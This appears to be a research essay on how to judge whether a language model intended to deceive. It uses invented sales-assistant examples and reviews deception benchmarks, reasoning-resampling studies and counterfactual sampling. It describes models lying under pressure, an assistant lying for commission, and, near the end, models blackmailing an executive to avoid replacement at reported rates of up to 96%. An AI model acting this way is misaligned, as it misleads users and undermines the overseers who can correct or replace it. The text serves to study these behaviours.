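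Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner address this by adding a variable, which in the student's case represents her sense of accomplishment. Here we could add a variable for whether the questions end. Guaranteeing both the purchase and an end to the questions brings the value of telling the truth to 14. Guaranteeing only one of them is not enough, so the purchase counts as intended.

For a real assistant, we would also have to ask where these values came from. Shkolnikov argues that a model's behaviour doesn't show that it has a further objective of its own when an objective supplied by training, a prompt or the surrounding software explains that behaviour. The 10 might just reflect the shop's instruction to sell.

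### False praise

The two lies about the battery are equally deceptive. When lies differ in their effects, adding another lie to the list of alternative replies can hide an intention to mislead.

Suppose a writer asks an assistant whether her short story is good. The assistant has ranked the story last for an editor, but it tells her the story is wonderful. It could instead have written a long report of invented strengths. The report would have convinced her more firmly but pleased her less, because it would have taken longer to read.

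| Reply | Her pleasure | Her false belief | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The praise | 5 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| The truth | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The more thorough lie | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

If the truth is the only alternative, the assistant intended both effects. Guaranteeing the pleasure alone raises the truth's score to 5 − 1 = 4, and guaranteeing the false belief alone raises it to 4 − 1 = 3. Guaranteeing both raises it to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, which is just enough.

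The verdict changes when the more thorough lie is added and the praise is compared with the best alternative. Guaranteeing the pleasure brings the thorough lie to 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so the pleasure alone was enough of a reason. Guaranteeing the false belief brings it only to 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. The pair of effects is therefore no longer the smallest sufficient group, and the assistant intended only to please her.

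The arithmetic is the same as for the philanthropist, whose interest in clinics disappeared when we added a second programme, but here the result is perverse. The thorough lie reaches 9 only because the assistant values her false belief. Once her pleasure was assured, the assistant would have misled her more, yet under the best-alternative rule this counts as evidence that it didn't intend to mislead her.

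On the one-at-a-time reading, any one alternative is enough, so comparing the false reply with the truthful one still shows that the assistant intended both effects, even if we add more lies to the list. This is a strong reason to prefer that reading for deception, provided that we keep absurd alternatives off the list.

Defenders of the best-alternative rule could exclude the thorough lie because it is neither a default nor something society would approve of. But the assistant might well have considered that lie, and defenders would be excluding it for a moral reason rather than because of a fact about the assistant's choice.

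The law in England and Wales deals with such cases differently. A jury may find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain to result from his act and he knew this. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* bases a definition on this idea. An agent that directly intends one outcome also *obliquely* intends a side effect if the side effect's probability, given either the act or the intended outcome, exceeds a chosen threshold. If a bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the passengers' deaths still count as obliquely intended, because they are certain if it does.

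Testing for such a side effect requires no utilities and no reference set. The assistant directly intended the writer's pleasure, and her false belief was certain to follow, so it obliquely intended the false belief even when the reference set includes the thorough lie. However, this standard is weaker than one requiring the false belief to be a reason for the reply. It would also cover a doctor who reassures a patient with a true diagnosis, knowing that the patient is bound to misunderstand it.

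### Was the lie an intentional act?

So far we have considered only what the assistant meant to achieve. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's Definition 4.1, the reply itself was an intentional act only if it had an alternative and no alternative was better. Among the four replies about the battery, the lie has the highest score, so it was intentional.

If the lie is the only reply in the range, it was not intentional, whatever the assistant stood to gain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a man who acts with a gun to his head. If the modeller treats obeying as his only feasible act, he didn't obey intentionally, but if the modeller also counts sacrificing his life as an option, he did, even though nothing else about the case has changed.

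If the range includes every string of tokens, the lie again fails the test, because some other denial will probably be slightly shorter, friendlier or more convincing. A denial that took 0.9 units of effort instead of 1 would score 13.1, which is enough to make the assistant's actual reply count as unintentional. The definition allows ties, so the reply could still pass if wording made no difference, but that is hard to believe of sales talk.

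Yang and colleagues measured a branching factor for science and mathematics questions that implies about 230,000 effective strings for a reply of 50 tokens. If small differences in utility were unrelated to how likely the model was to produce each string, a given reply would have roughly one chance in 230,000 of being the best. The same is true of truthful replies, so almost everything a language model wrote would count as an accident.

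A short list can cause the same problem, as it did for Bob when we added the false claim for the painting. If the assistant had told the clumsier lie, which scores 12, that lie would count as unintentional once we added the better lie to the list.

Grouping replies by meaning avoids this. If the assistant is equally likely to use either wording of the denial, denying the fault has an average value of 12.5, compared with 4 for admitting it. Denial is the best answer, so the assistant denied the fault intentionally, whichever wording it used. Changing how often it uses each wording would change the average but not the conclusion here, because both denials score far more than the truth.

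A language model may not pick the best act even from a short list. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid with a key and a locked door, using only four possible moves. They inferred from its behaviour how much it valued each position, and estimated from its internal activity where it believed it was. By those estimates, its moves were worth on average 0.467 less than the best available move when it had to move at once, and 0.268 less after it had reasoned. In three cases it correctly reported that a wall was in the way and chose that direction anyway.

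By these estimates, some of the moves would be unintentional under Definition 4.1. But the estimates are rough. After reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the moves in situations that Okcu and colleagues had held back for testing, so part of the loss may come from errors in those values.

### Blame for the false belief

Blame depends on the probability of the false belief, so we need a new set of invented numbers. Suppose the customer ends up with the false belief with a probability of 0.9 after the lie, 0.05 after the truth and 0.4 after an evasion such as "Batteries vary a lot". The truth costs the assistant 5 more than the lie, because it then has to arrange an inspection. The evasion costs no more than the lie. If N, the number that determines how much costs count, is 10, then the blame relative to each alternative is:

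- **Truth:** (0.9 − 0.05) × (10 − 5) ÷ 10 = 0.425
- **Evasion:** (0.9 − 0.4) × (10 − 0) ÷ 10 = 0.5

The degree of blameworthiness is 0.5, the higher of the two values. It comes from the evasion, even though the evasion would still have misled many customers, because the assistant would have lost nothing by giving it instead of the lie. Without the evasion, the degree would fall to 0.425. If the only alternative were another equally convincing lie, it would be 0.

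A higher N gives cost less weight. At N = 20, the truth scores 0.85 × 15 ÷ 20, or about 0.64, which is higher than the evasion's score. The truth overtakes the evasion at an N of about 12, and nothing in the case determines whether N should be above or below 12.

Beckers ignores cost in his degree of responsibility and compares the act with the alternative that makes the outcome least likely, which here is the truth. He adds a term for how much more likely the act was to *cause* the outcome, but the modeller chooses its weight. With a weight of zero, the degree is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. Removing the truth from the range would lower it to 0.5, but would not change Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree, which the evasion determines.

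Including gibberish among the alternatives can distort the verdict more here than it did in the comparison of intended outcomes. Suppose a random string would have only a 0.2 probability of leaving the customer with the false belief, at no extra cost. Counting it as an alternative raises the assistant's blame from 0.5 to 0.7 because the assistant didn't reply with nonsense. We could give the string a high cost for annoying the customer, but it seems simpler to leave it out as something nobody would seriously suggest.

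Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the choice of costs depends partly on the modeller. An act's difficulty and dangers are clearly costs. But if we also counted a lost sale as a cost of telling the truth, an assistant that gained more from lying could receive less blame for the lie.

The probabilities can also be those the agent should have assigned, rather than its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings and believes it is safe. They would judge him by the probability of harm he should have assigned. Similarly, an assistant that wrongly expected customers to ignore its denials shouldn't escape blame if the shop's records showed customers usually believed them.

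### What counts as a change in behaviour?

When we don't know the assistant's values, our only test is to guarantee an outcome and see whether its behaviour changes. The result then depends on how different two replies must be before we count them as different behaviour.

With the finest grain, any reply with different wording counts as an alternative. An experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows why this fails. Thinking Machines gave a Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, where identical replies would be expected, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Thinking Machines traced the variation to the number of other requests on the server, which affects the order of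 the arithmetic and so how the computer rounds its results. When they removed this dependence, all 1,000 replies were identical.

The most common reply appeared 78 times, so two replies drawn at random from the 1,000 would differ at least 92% of the time. If an experimenter had added a sentence guaranteeing some outcome before the second reply was drawn, the model would almost always have seemed to intend that outcome, even if the sentence had no effect on the reply.

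Applied strictly, Ward and colleagues' test would give the opposite result. It requires the smallest set of guaranteed outcomes that changes the agent's policy. If the reply changes even when no outcome is guaranteed, that set is empty, and by this test the model intended nothing. So an experimenter who counts a change in wording as a different reply can reach either verdict about any outcome, depending on whether they also repeat the original prompt.

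A better method is to compare many replies to each prompt. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) score how similar in meaning the replies to the original prompt are to one another and to the replies to an altered prompt. They then repeatedly shuffle all the replies into two random groups to find how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed.

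Rauba and colleagues tried this by adding instructions such as "Act as a doctor" to a medical question. None of the four medical roles significantly changed the replies of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, but the doctor role did change those of two smaller models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. So an added sentence that ought to be irrelevant can change a model's replies by more than sampling noise. They also propose control changes, such as a different patient's name, to measure how often the method detects a change where there should be none. But we can't tell from a similarity score whether the model moved from a lie to the truth or to another lie.

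A fixed list of answers does provide this information. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) limits models to six reply codes, such as choosing option A, vetoing or deferring, with one code for replies that fit none of the others. Jia's score is the share of correct responses to a relevant change minus the share of changed responses to an irrelevant one. If our assistant switched answers in 70% of trials when we guaranteed the false belief, but also in 60% when we mentioned the weather, we should credit it with only 10 points.

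In one of Jia's experiments, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-Max ignored the irrelevant cue every time. The task was easy because the relevant part of the prompt contained the code for the right action, so we shouldn't expect the models to do so as consistently in a sales conversation.

The list of answers can also be too short. Suppose we sort replies only into lies and truths in the false praise example. If we guarantee the writer's pleasure, the assistant does best by switching from the praise, which scores 8, to the more thorough lie, which now scores 9. Both replies are lies, so we see no change and wrongly conclude that pleasing her was no part of its reason. If we list all three answers separately, we detect the switch and correctly conclude that it intended to please her.

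Even with three replies available, the behavioural test doesn't show that the assistant intended the false belief. If we guarantee that belief alone, the praise still scores 8, the thorough lie 5 and the truth 3, so the assistant doesn't change its reply. If we guarantee both effects, all three replies score 8 and it may well switch. But guaranteeing the pleasure alone is already enough to make it switch, so the pair isn't the smallest set of effects that does so. So the test agrees with the best-alternative rule. Theorem 14, by which the test should agree with Ward and colleagues' definition, therefore fails here if we apply that definition to one alternative at a time.

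The test records only that the reply changed. A researcher who reads the new reply would also notice that the assistant moved to a lie that misleads the writer more, which is good evidence of what it values. The researcher would still have to rule out other effects of the prompt. Smith and colleagues point out that a new context can easily alter a model's beliefs, and that models tend to treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. For example, a sentence saying that the writer is already delighted might lead the assistant to act out a cheerful scene.

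### Ranges and verdicts

| Question | Range or grain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What did the battery lie aim at? | Truth | False belief |
| What did the battery lie aim at? | Random string, or a refusal | False belief and answering |
| What did the battery lie aim at? | Clumsier lie | Neither |
| What did the battery lie aim at? | Truth and clumsier lie | False belief |
| What did the battery lie aim at? | Truth and random string | Best alternative: false belief. Any one: false belief and answering |
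| What did the praise aim at? | Truth | Pleasure and false belief |
| What did the praise aim at? | More thorough lie | Pleasure |
| What did the praise aim at? | Truth and more thorough lie | Best alternative: pleasure. Any one: pleasure and false belief |
| Was the battery lie an intentional act? | No other reply | No |
| Was the battery lie an intentional act? | Truth, random string and clumsier lie | Yes |
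| Was the battery lie an intentional act? | Every string | Almost certainly not |
| How much blame, with N = 10? | Equally convincing lie | 0 |
| How much blame, with N = 10? | Truth | 0.425 |
| How much blame, with N = 10? | Truth and evasion | 0.5 |
| Does guaranteed pleasure change the praise? | Exact wording | Yes, but so might repeating the prompt |
| Does guaranteed pleasure change the praise? | Praise, thorough lie or truth | Yes |
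| Does guaranteed pleasure change the praise? | Lie or truth | No |

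## When was a truthful reply a live option for the model?

When the only alternative on the list was a clumsier lie, the calculation cleared the assistant of meaning to mislead its customer. To put the truth on the list, an accuser has to show that it was a *live option*, a reply that was open to the model in that situation. "Open" can mean several things. For the assistant that denied the battery fault, there are at least five criteria by which admitting the fault could count as a live option:

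- **Information.** The assistant had the information that the phone had a fault.
- **Probability.** Given exactly the same prompt again, it would admit the fault more often than some set rate, such as 1% of the time.
- **Small change.** It would normally admit the fault if the prompt or the incentive were slightly different.
- **Format.** Neither the format of the reply nor the sampler ruled out an admission.
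- **Reasoning.** It considered admitting the fault before it replied.

### Did the model have the information?

The assistant had the battery record in its prompt. But models learn most facts in training, and then there is no such record to point to. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, get around this by asking a model about the same fact with and without a reason to lie. They collected more than 1,500 examples, each about a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has four steps:

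1. A *pressure prompt* puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, and the model replies.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no claims, two indirect questions follow.
3. A judge model works out what each reply says about the claim.
4. A program compares the results. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, and a reply under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie.

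Ren and colleagues don't count evasive replies as lies, or replies from a model whose neutral answers were inconsistent. They list lying rates for ten models, all from early 2025 or before, and the rates range from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

The neutral answers are good evidence that a model has the information, but they don't show how likely it was to tell the truth under pressure. A model that lies in half the examples might be certain to lie in those and never lie in the others, or it might have a 50% chance of lying in each one. The procedure also doesn't test intention. Ren and colleagues say they built the intent to mislead into the situations and did not check for it separately.

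In one category of examples, the prompt supplies the facts and encourages the model to tell someone a false story. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), these examples have no neutral questions because the model already has the facts in front of it. The assistant likewise has the battery record in front of it. But a model can overlook a line in a long document, so the evidence is stronger if the assistant also acts on the record, for instance by listing the phone for inspection. Smith and colleagues consider such actions the most convincing kind of evidence, and point out that a model that only converses can't provide it.

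### Can a prompt change what the model believes?

Comparing neutral answers with answers under pressure assumes that the model believes the same thing in both contexts. Smith and colleagues object that a prompt may change the belief, in which case the answer under pressure is a sincere mistake.

Smith and colleagues' main example is a prompt that tells Google's Gemini that it is Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then says it is Qwen, which looks like a lie because it gives its real name when the prompt is empty. But when they told Gemini it could stop role-playing and asked about its identity, it still said it was Qwen. It gave up the claim only after long questioning with strong contrary evidence, or in response to prompts like those used to get around a model's safety training. When the original prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", the same invitation to stop role-playing was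 enough to make Gemini give up the claim. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt without "Pretend" changed what Gemini believed about itself.

They contrast this with the role-playing in MASK. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret agent who has covered up a security breach and must now answer the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all the documents were secure, but it also wrote stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. Telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always ended such performances. When they asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. So the model may have kept its belief but been writing fiction rather than trying to mislead anyone.

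Ren and colleagues have some evidence to the contrary. After GPT-4o replied, they asked it whether it had lied, in a way designed to remove the pressure to lie, for example by taking the model out of its role. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases they had classed as clearly honest or dishonest. This suggests that the model usually still had the information. It doesn't rule out that the model was writing fiction, since a novelist would also agree that a character's statement was false.

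Looking inside the model may not settle whether a truthful reply was a live option. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined a pattern of internal activity that normally distinguishes factual answers from non-factual ones. In one conversation, the model discussed the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The pattern stayed roughly the same for general questions but reversed for questions related to the conversation, so that factual answers now looked non-factual. The model's beliefs may have changed, or the pattern may have stopped tracking them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) addresses the same problem using the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realised the role.

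Whether the shopping assistant could sincerely deny the battery fault depends largely on what else the shop wrote in the prompt. "You are Max, our keenest salesman" gives the assistant a role but no reason to doubt the battery record. If the shop instead wrote "Our fault records are out of date", the assistant would have a reason to disbelieve the record and could deny the fault sincerely, even though it would have reported the fault without that sentence.

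### How often would the model tell the truth?

To estimate the probability of an admission, we can send the model the same prompt many times and count the replies that admit the fault. If an admission has probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the assistant admits the fault in 1% of conversations on average, the chance that 100 samples include at least one admission is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. More than a third of the time, they would include none. With 300 samples the chance of seeing an admission rises to 95%, so if none appears, we can say with 95% confidence that the probability of an admission is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples without an admission. A single admission in 300 samples is also hard to interpret, because it is compatible with any probability from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

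Errors in sorting replies into admissions and denials matter more when admissions are rare. If a judge mistakes 1% of denials for admissions, 300 denials will produce three false admissions on average. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 MASK examples by hand and agreed with their automated procedure on 86.4% of them. That may be accurate enough to compare models, but not to find a reply that occurs once in 300 times. Someone should therefore read every apparent admission.

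Some replies are also only partly true. Smith and colleagues give the example of a church whose staff know that it has rodents. When a visitor asked about this, the model said that the staff knew of a problem, but invented the details that the animals stayed well away from the sanctuary and that a pest control firm was dealing with them. MASK marked the reply as honest because it checked only the claim about whether the staff knew. Similarly, "Yes, but we've repaired this one" would admit the battery fault and still mislead the customer.

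#### Where could a threshold come from?

Even if we know the exact probability of a truthful reply, we have to decide how high it must be for the truth to count as a live option. The threshold shouldn't depend on the number of customers, because how busy the shop is doesn't affect what was open to the assistant in one conversation. At a probability of 0.1%, an assistant that answers 10,000 such questions a day will tell the truth about ten times, but the probability in each conversation is still 0.1%.

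We could also compare the rate of truthful reports with a baseline. Suppose the assistant reports a fault in 1% of conversations when the record lists one, and also in 1% when the record is clean. The true reports are then probably accidental. If the rates are instead 5% and 1%, the record evidently makes a difference. This comparison shows whether the assistant's admissions depend on the facts, but not how common they must be for a truthful reply to count as a live option.

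Whether a truthful reply was a live option also depends on the sampler's settings. In the earlier example, halving the temperature cut the chance of "Yes" from 12% to 2%. With a threshold of 5%, the truth would be a live option at the first temperature but not at the second.

None of these proposals solves the problem of the consistent liar. It seems best to use the probability of a truthful reply only to show that such a reply was a live option, not to rule it out. If the assistant often admits the fault in the same context, it could have done so this time, but if it never does, we need other evidence to tell whether it could have.

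### Would a small change bring out the truth?

Deceptive answers seem to change more easily than honest ones. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) gave models scenarios with an honest and a deceptive option, then varied the words, the punctuation or the order of the options without changing the meaning. Models that had recommended the honest option rarely switched, but for a substantial share of the deceptive recommendations, these changes were enough to make the model recommend honesty instead.

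Ren and colleagues tried a less neutral change by adding an instruction to be honest and truthful. This raised the honesty scores of two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. Both models still lied in many cases, so by this criterion a truthful reply was a live option in some examples but not in others.

The result depends on which changes we count as small. If we add "The record lists a fault, so tell her", almost any assistant will tell the customer, but we have given it the answer. A fair change should at least leave the question and the available information alone. Even a tiny change can be unsuitable. The model trained to give Alice wrong answers would presumably give right ones if we changed the name to "Alison", but this would hardly show that it had considered telling Alice the truth. Smith and colleagues add that training may have taught the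 model that the name changes which answer is right.

They would class the Alice model's wrong answers as *conditioned deception*, an innate or learned response to a cue, like an opossum playing dead when it feels threatened. In *tactical deception*, such as the poker player's bluff, the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's mind. As with the whining dog, we can tell the two apart by changing whether the deception would work. A tactical deceiver has no reason to keep denying the fault to a customer who has already seen the record, but a conditioned one may still deny it.

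Changing the incentive may not show whether an admission was available. Suppose we guarantee the sale, as in Ward and colleagues' behavioural test. If the assistant then admits the fault, we learn both that an admission was available and that the sale was part of the reason for the lie. If it still denies the fault, we can't tell whether it was indifferent to the sale or would never have admitted the fault at all. Paraphrases can help because they test whether an admission is available without changing what the assistant stands to gain.

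### Did the format or the sampler exclude it?

Some prompts rule out the honest reply a model would usually give. Smith and colleagues discuss one in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help him make a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Models normally refuse such requests, but these instructions don't allow a refusal. The model may therefore have read them as telling it to refuse by giving a wrong letter, even though a wrong letter looks like an attempt to mislead the user.

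Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would have left out that explanation, although Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma may have intended to deceive the user but been unable to leave it out.

Gemma's explanations also show that a model can still give a reply that breaks a format instruction. The user had asked for only a letter, but Gemma wrote several sentences. In the secret agent scene, the President demanded a yes or no, but Gemini began with a speech. Both models could have refused, though that would have meant disobeying an instruction.

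Software can limit a model's replies more strictly than a prompt can. If a program accepts only the tokens A to D, a refusal has zero probability, whatever scores the network assigns. A top-p threshold can also reduce an unlikely reply's probability to zero. Experimenters can also add or remove options to see how a model responds. Anyone judging whether a truthful reply was available should therefore check the program around the model as well as the prompt.

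The format criterion is the easiest to check, but passing it is weak evidence that a reply was a live option. If the assistant can write free text and the sampler cuts nothing off, every string passes.

### Did the truth come up in the model's reasoning?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply. If the assistant writes "I could tell her about the fault, but then she won't buy it", it has explicitly considered telling the truth. Its reasoning may be less explicit than this, so researchers have looked for ways to find out which replies were still possible at each stage.

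#### Reading the options before the model answers

Okcu and colleagues tested a model that had to find its way through a grid. They stopped its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, added a phrase that forced it to answer, and recorded the probabilities of the four possible moves. Over 1,276 decisions, the move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

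In 37% of decisions, the model's preference had settled before it mentioned any move as a candidate, so the text alone would have been misleading about how the model chose. Similarly, the shopping assistant may have considered an admission even if its reasoning never mentions one.

In another experiment, they inserted a single sentence into the reasoning. It made the model appear to double-check the grid and find that its second-choice move was correct. They then forced an answer. In the 201 cases where this move wasn't the one the model eventually made, the effect depended on how probable the eventual move already was:

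| Probability of the eventual move | Switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the inserted sentence mattered. One sentence was usually enough to make the model prefer a move, even if the move's original probability was 5% or less. This is another reason not to exclude a truthful reply just because it is improbable. But the inserted sentence stated that the move was correct. If we wrote "I've checked, and honesty is best here" into the assistant's reasoning and it then admitted the fault, we would know that it can follow such a thought, but not that it would ever have had the thought on its own.

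#### Sentences the model would have written itself

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address this problem by letting the model write the new sentence. They cut the reasoning off at a chosen point and have the model continue from there many times. They call an intervention *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and *off-policy* if not, as when a researcher writes the sentence or copies it from another model.

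Macar and colleagues compared the two in a scenario where the model plays Alex, a company's AI assistant. Alex reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and will wipe Alex at five o'clock. Some models respond by blackmailing him. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns. Off-policy sentences had little effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail. Sentences the model had produced itself had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail completely.

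In the grid experiment, by contrast, a sentence from outside worked very well, probably because Okcu and colleagues' sentence named the answer and the model then had to choose at once. Alex could go on reasoning, and Macar and colleagues found that models often ignored inserted sentences or soon overrode them. An experimenter who inserts an honest thought and still gets a lie therefore can't conclude that the model couldn't have answered honestly, because the thought may not have fitted the rest of the reasoning.

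Removing a thought is just as tricky, because the model may write it again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues count how many times they have to intervene before an idea stops coming back, and call this its *resilience*. Statements about self-preservation, such as the claim that Alex's survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail, while sentences that set out a plan had more. A reason that appears in the text may have very little effect on what the model does, and the same could be true of an honest option. An assistant might write "I could tell her" as a formality and be no more likely to tell her.

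#### At what point should we measure?

Resampling from different points shows when a truthful reply stops being a live option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant admits the fault in 20% of samples that start right after the prompt. The figure drops to 4% in samples that start after it writes "She won't buy it if I tell her", and to zero after "So I'll say there are no faults". In this example, telling the truth was a live option at the start but no longer one just before the reply.

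For judging deception, it seems right to measure which replies were live options at the start, before the model decided to lie. That decision is part of what we are judging, and if we measured after it, a model that planned its lie carefully would have fewer live options than one that blurted it out. We don't excuse a person's lie on the grounds that he was sure to tell it once he had made up his mind.

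A clean record of reasoning is still limited evidence. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They selected chains of reasoning that led to the wrong answer without mentioning the hint, then copied longer and longer parts of these into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the wrong answer more often as the copied part grew, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small steps in the reasoning. A commission could likewise steer the assistant away from the truth without the reasoning ever mentioning either.

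### Would this same reply have been different?

Resampling shows how often the assistant would admit the fault, but the customer may want to know whether the reply she received would have been truthful if the sale had been certain. To find out, researchers change the prompt accordingly and generate the reply again with the same random noise.

Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue with new noise, it may say something unrelated, such as thanking the user for asking. If we reuse the original noise, it says that purple is the colour of lavender. This reply keeps the structure of the original and changes only what follows from the new colour.

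They use a sampler that works by the *Gumbel-max* method. It gives each token a random number from the Gumbel distribution and picks the token with the largest value of

log(probability of the token) + noise for that token.

With noise from this distribution, each token wins with exactly its own probability. Suppose "No" has a probability of 0.88 and "Yes" 0.12, and the noise is 0.5 for "No" and 1.2 for "Yes". The totals are −0.13 + 0.5 = 0.37 and −2.12 + 1.2 = −0.92, so the assistant says "No". Now suppose that guaranteeing the sale changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. With the same noise, the totals are −0.51 + 0.5 = −0.01 and −0.92 + 1.2 = 0.28, so in this conversation the assistant would have given the truthful answer, "Yes", if the sale had been certain.

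Usually nobody has recorded the random noise used to sample the reply. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer which noise values could have produced the observed text. In our example, 88 of every 100 runs produce "No" under the original prompt. If the new prompt lowers the chance of "No" to 60%, 28 of those 88 runs become "Yes" with the same noise. So given that the assistant said "No", the chance that it would have said "Yes" under the new prompt is 28 ÷ 88, or about 32%. Fresh samples from the new prompt would be "Yes" 40% of the time.

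Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 40% describes the assistant's behaviour when the sale is certain. The 32% describes what would have happened in a conversation where it had lied. The 32% is lower because a run that produced "No" probably had noise that favoured "No". Pona and colleagues note that, at the level of tokens, keeping the noise always raises the probability of the observed token. Keeping it may also mislead if the new prompt changes what "No" means. If the prompt asks "Is the battery sound?", the old noise still favours "No", which is now the truthful reply.

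The 32% also depends on assuming that the sampler uses the Gumbel-max method. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that two causal models can match on every probability, including those after interventions, and still differ on what would have happened in a particular case. For example, a sampler that drew separate noise for every possible prompt would have the same probabilities as ours. With that sampler, we could learn nothing from the original "No" about the noise under the new prompt, so the figure would be 40%.

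For an agent that uses tools, we also have to hold random events in the outside world fixed. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) do this in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* for an agent that configures a mobile phone network. They hold the agent's noise fixed, infer the network's noise from what happened, and use a simulator to estimate what would have happened under a different instruction. In their tests, the average error in predicted data rates was 0.15, compared with 0.28 when they simply reran the real system. To do the same, a shop would need a comparable simulator of its customers.

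If we hold the sampling noise fixed, we can't tell whether the model could have replied truthfully in the original context, because the same prompt with the same noise would produce the same lie again. To find that out, we have to let the noise vary, as resampling does.

### When the criteria disagree

Four invented assistants, all of which deny the battery fault, show how far the criteria can come apart:

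- **The commission.** The assistant reads the record and reasons that an admission would lose it the commission. It denies the fault in all of 3,000 samples, but admits it when there is no commission.
- **The guess.** The assistant never opens the record. It reports a fault in 5% of samples, whether or not the phone has one.
- **The copied denial.** The assistant has the record but copies its answer from a sample dialogue in the shop's instructions. It admits the fault in 3% of samples. Neither paraphrases nor changes in the incentive make a difference, and its reasoning doesn't mention the fault.
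- **The two buttons.** The assistant reads the record and reasons that it ought to report the fault. The shop's software lets it send only "No known faults" or "Please ask in store".

| Case | Information | Probability above 1% | Small change | Format | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guess | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Copied denial | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
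| Two buttons | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The probability criterion gets the two clearest cases wrong. It excludes the truthful reply for the assistant that lied for a commission and includes it for the one that was guessing. Information and format look like minimum requirements, since we can't expect an assistant to report a fault it doesn't know about or has no means of reporting. Beyond these, the best evidence that a truthful reply was a live option is that the assistant admits the fault when something relevant changes, or that it considered admitting the fault and decided against it, and the commission case has both kinds of evidence.

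The copied denial is harder to judge. The assistant had the information and could have written anything. I would be reluctant to exclude a truthful reply from the alternatives, because the assistant occasionally did admit the fault. But nothing suggests that its denial responded to the customer or the sale, so it looks more like conditioned than tactical deception. Comparing the denial with the truthful reply may well show that the assistant had no purpose in denying the fault.

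The software offered the model only two buttons, "No known faults" and "Please ask in store". The model could not admit the fault, but it could have avoided deceiving the customer by choosing "Please ask in store", which would not have told her anything false. If "No known faults" had been the only button, we would have to ask whether an agent can intend to deceive when it has no other reply.

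## What happens when experimenters add or remove options?

The software in the last example gave the assistant only two buttons. Experimenters have similarly controlled real models' options, either by removing the harmless ones or by adding one. If a model stops blackmailing or lying once it has a harmless alternative, we should learn something about why it did so before. How much we learn depends on what else the experimenter changed.

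### Blackmail or replacement

In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), models played Alex, an email agent that can blackmail an executive, Kyle, over his affair to avoid being replaced. Macar and colleagues later used the same agent. In the main version, the prompt also gave Alex the goal of serving American interests, a goal the company was abandoning. Anthropic ran 16 models 100 times each. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, GPT-4o in 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

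Anthropic wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed the only option that would work. Employees had already tried to change Kyle's mind and failed. The chief executive and the rest of the board could not be reached, and the people next in line for Kyle's job agreed with him. This pushed any misbehaviour into a single category, which made it easier to count and compare across models. Anthropic also kept revising the prompts to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave.

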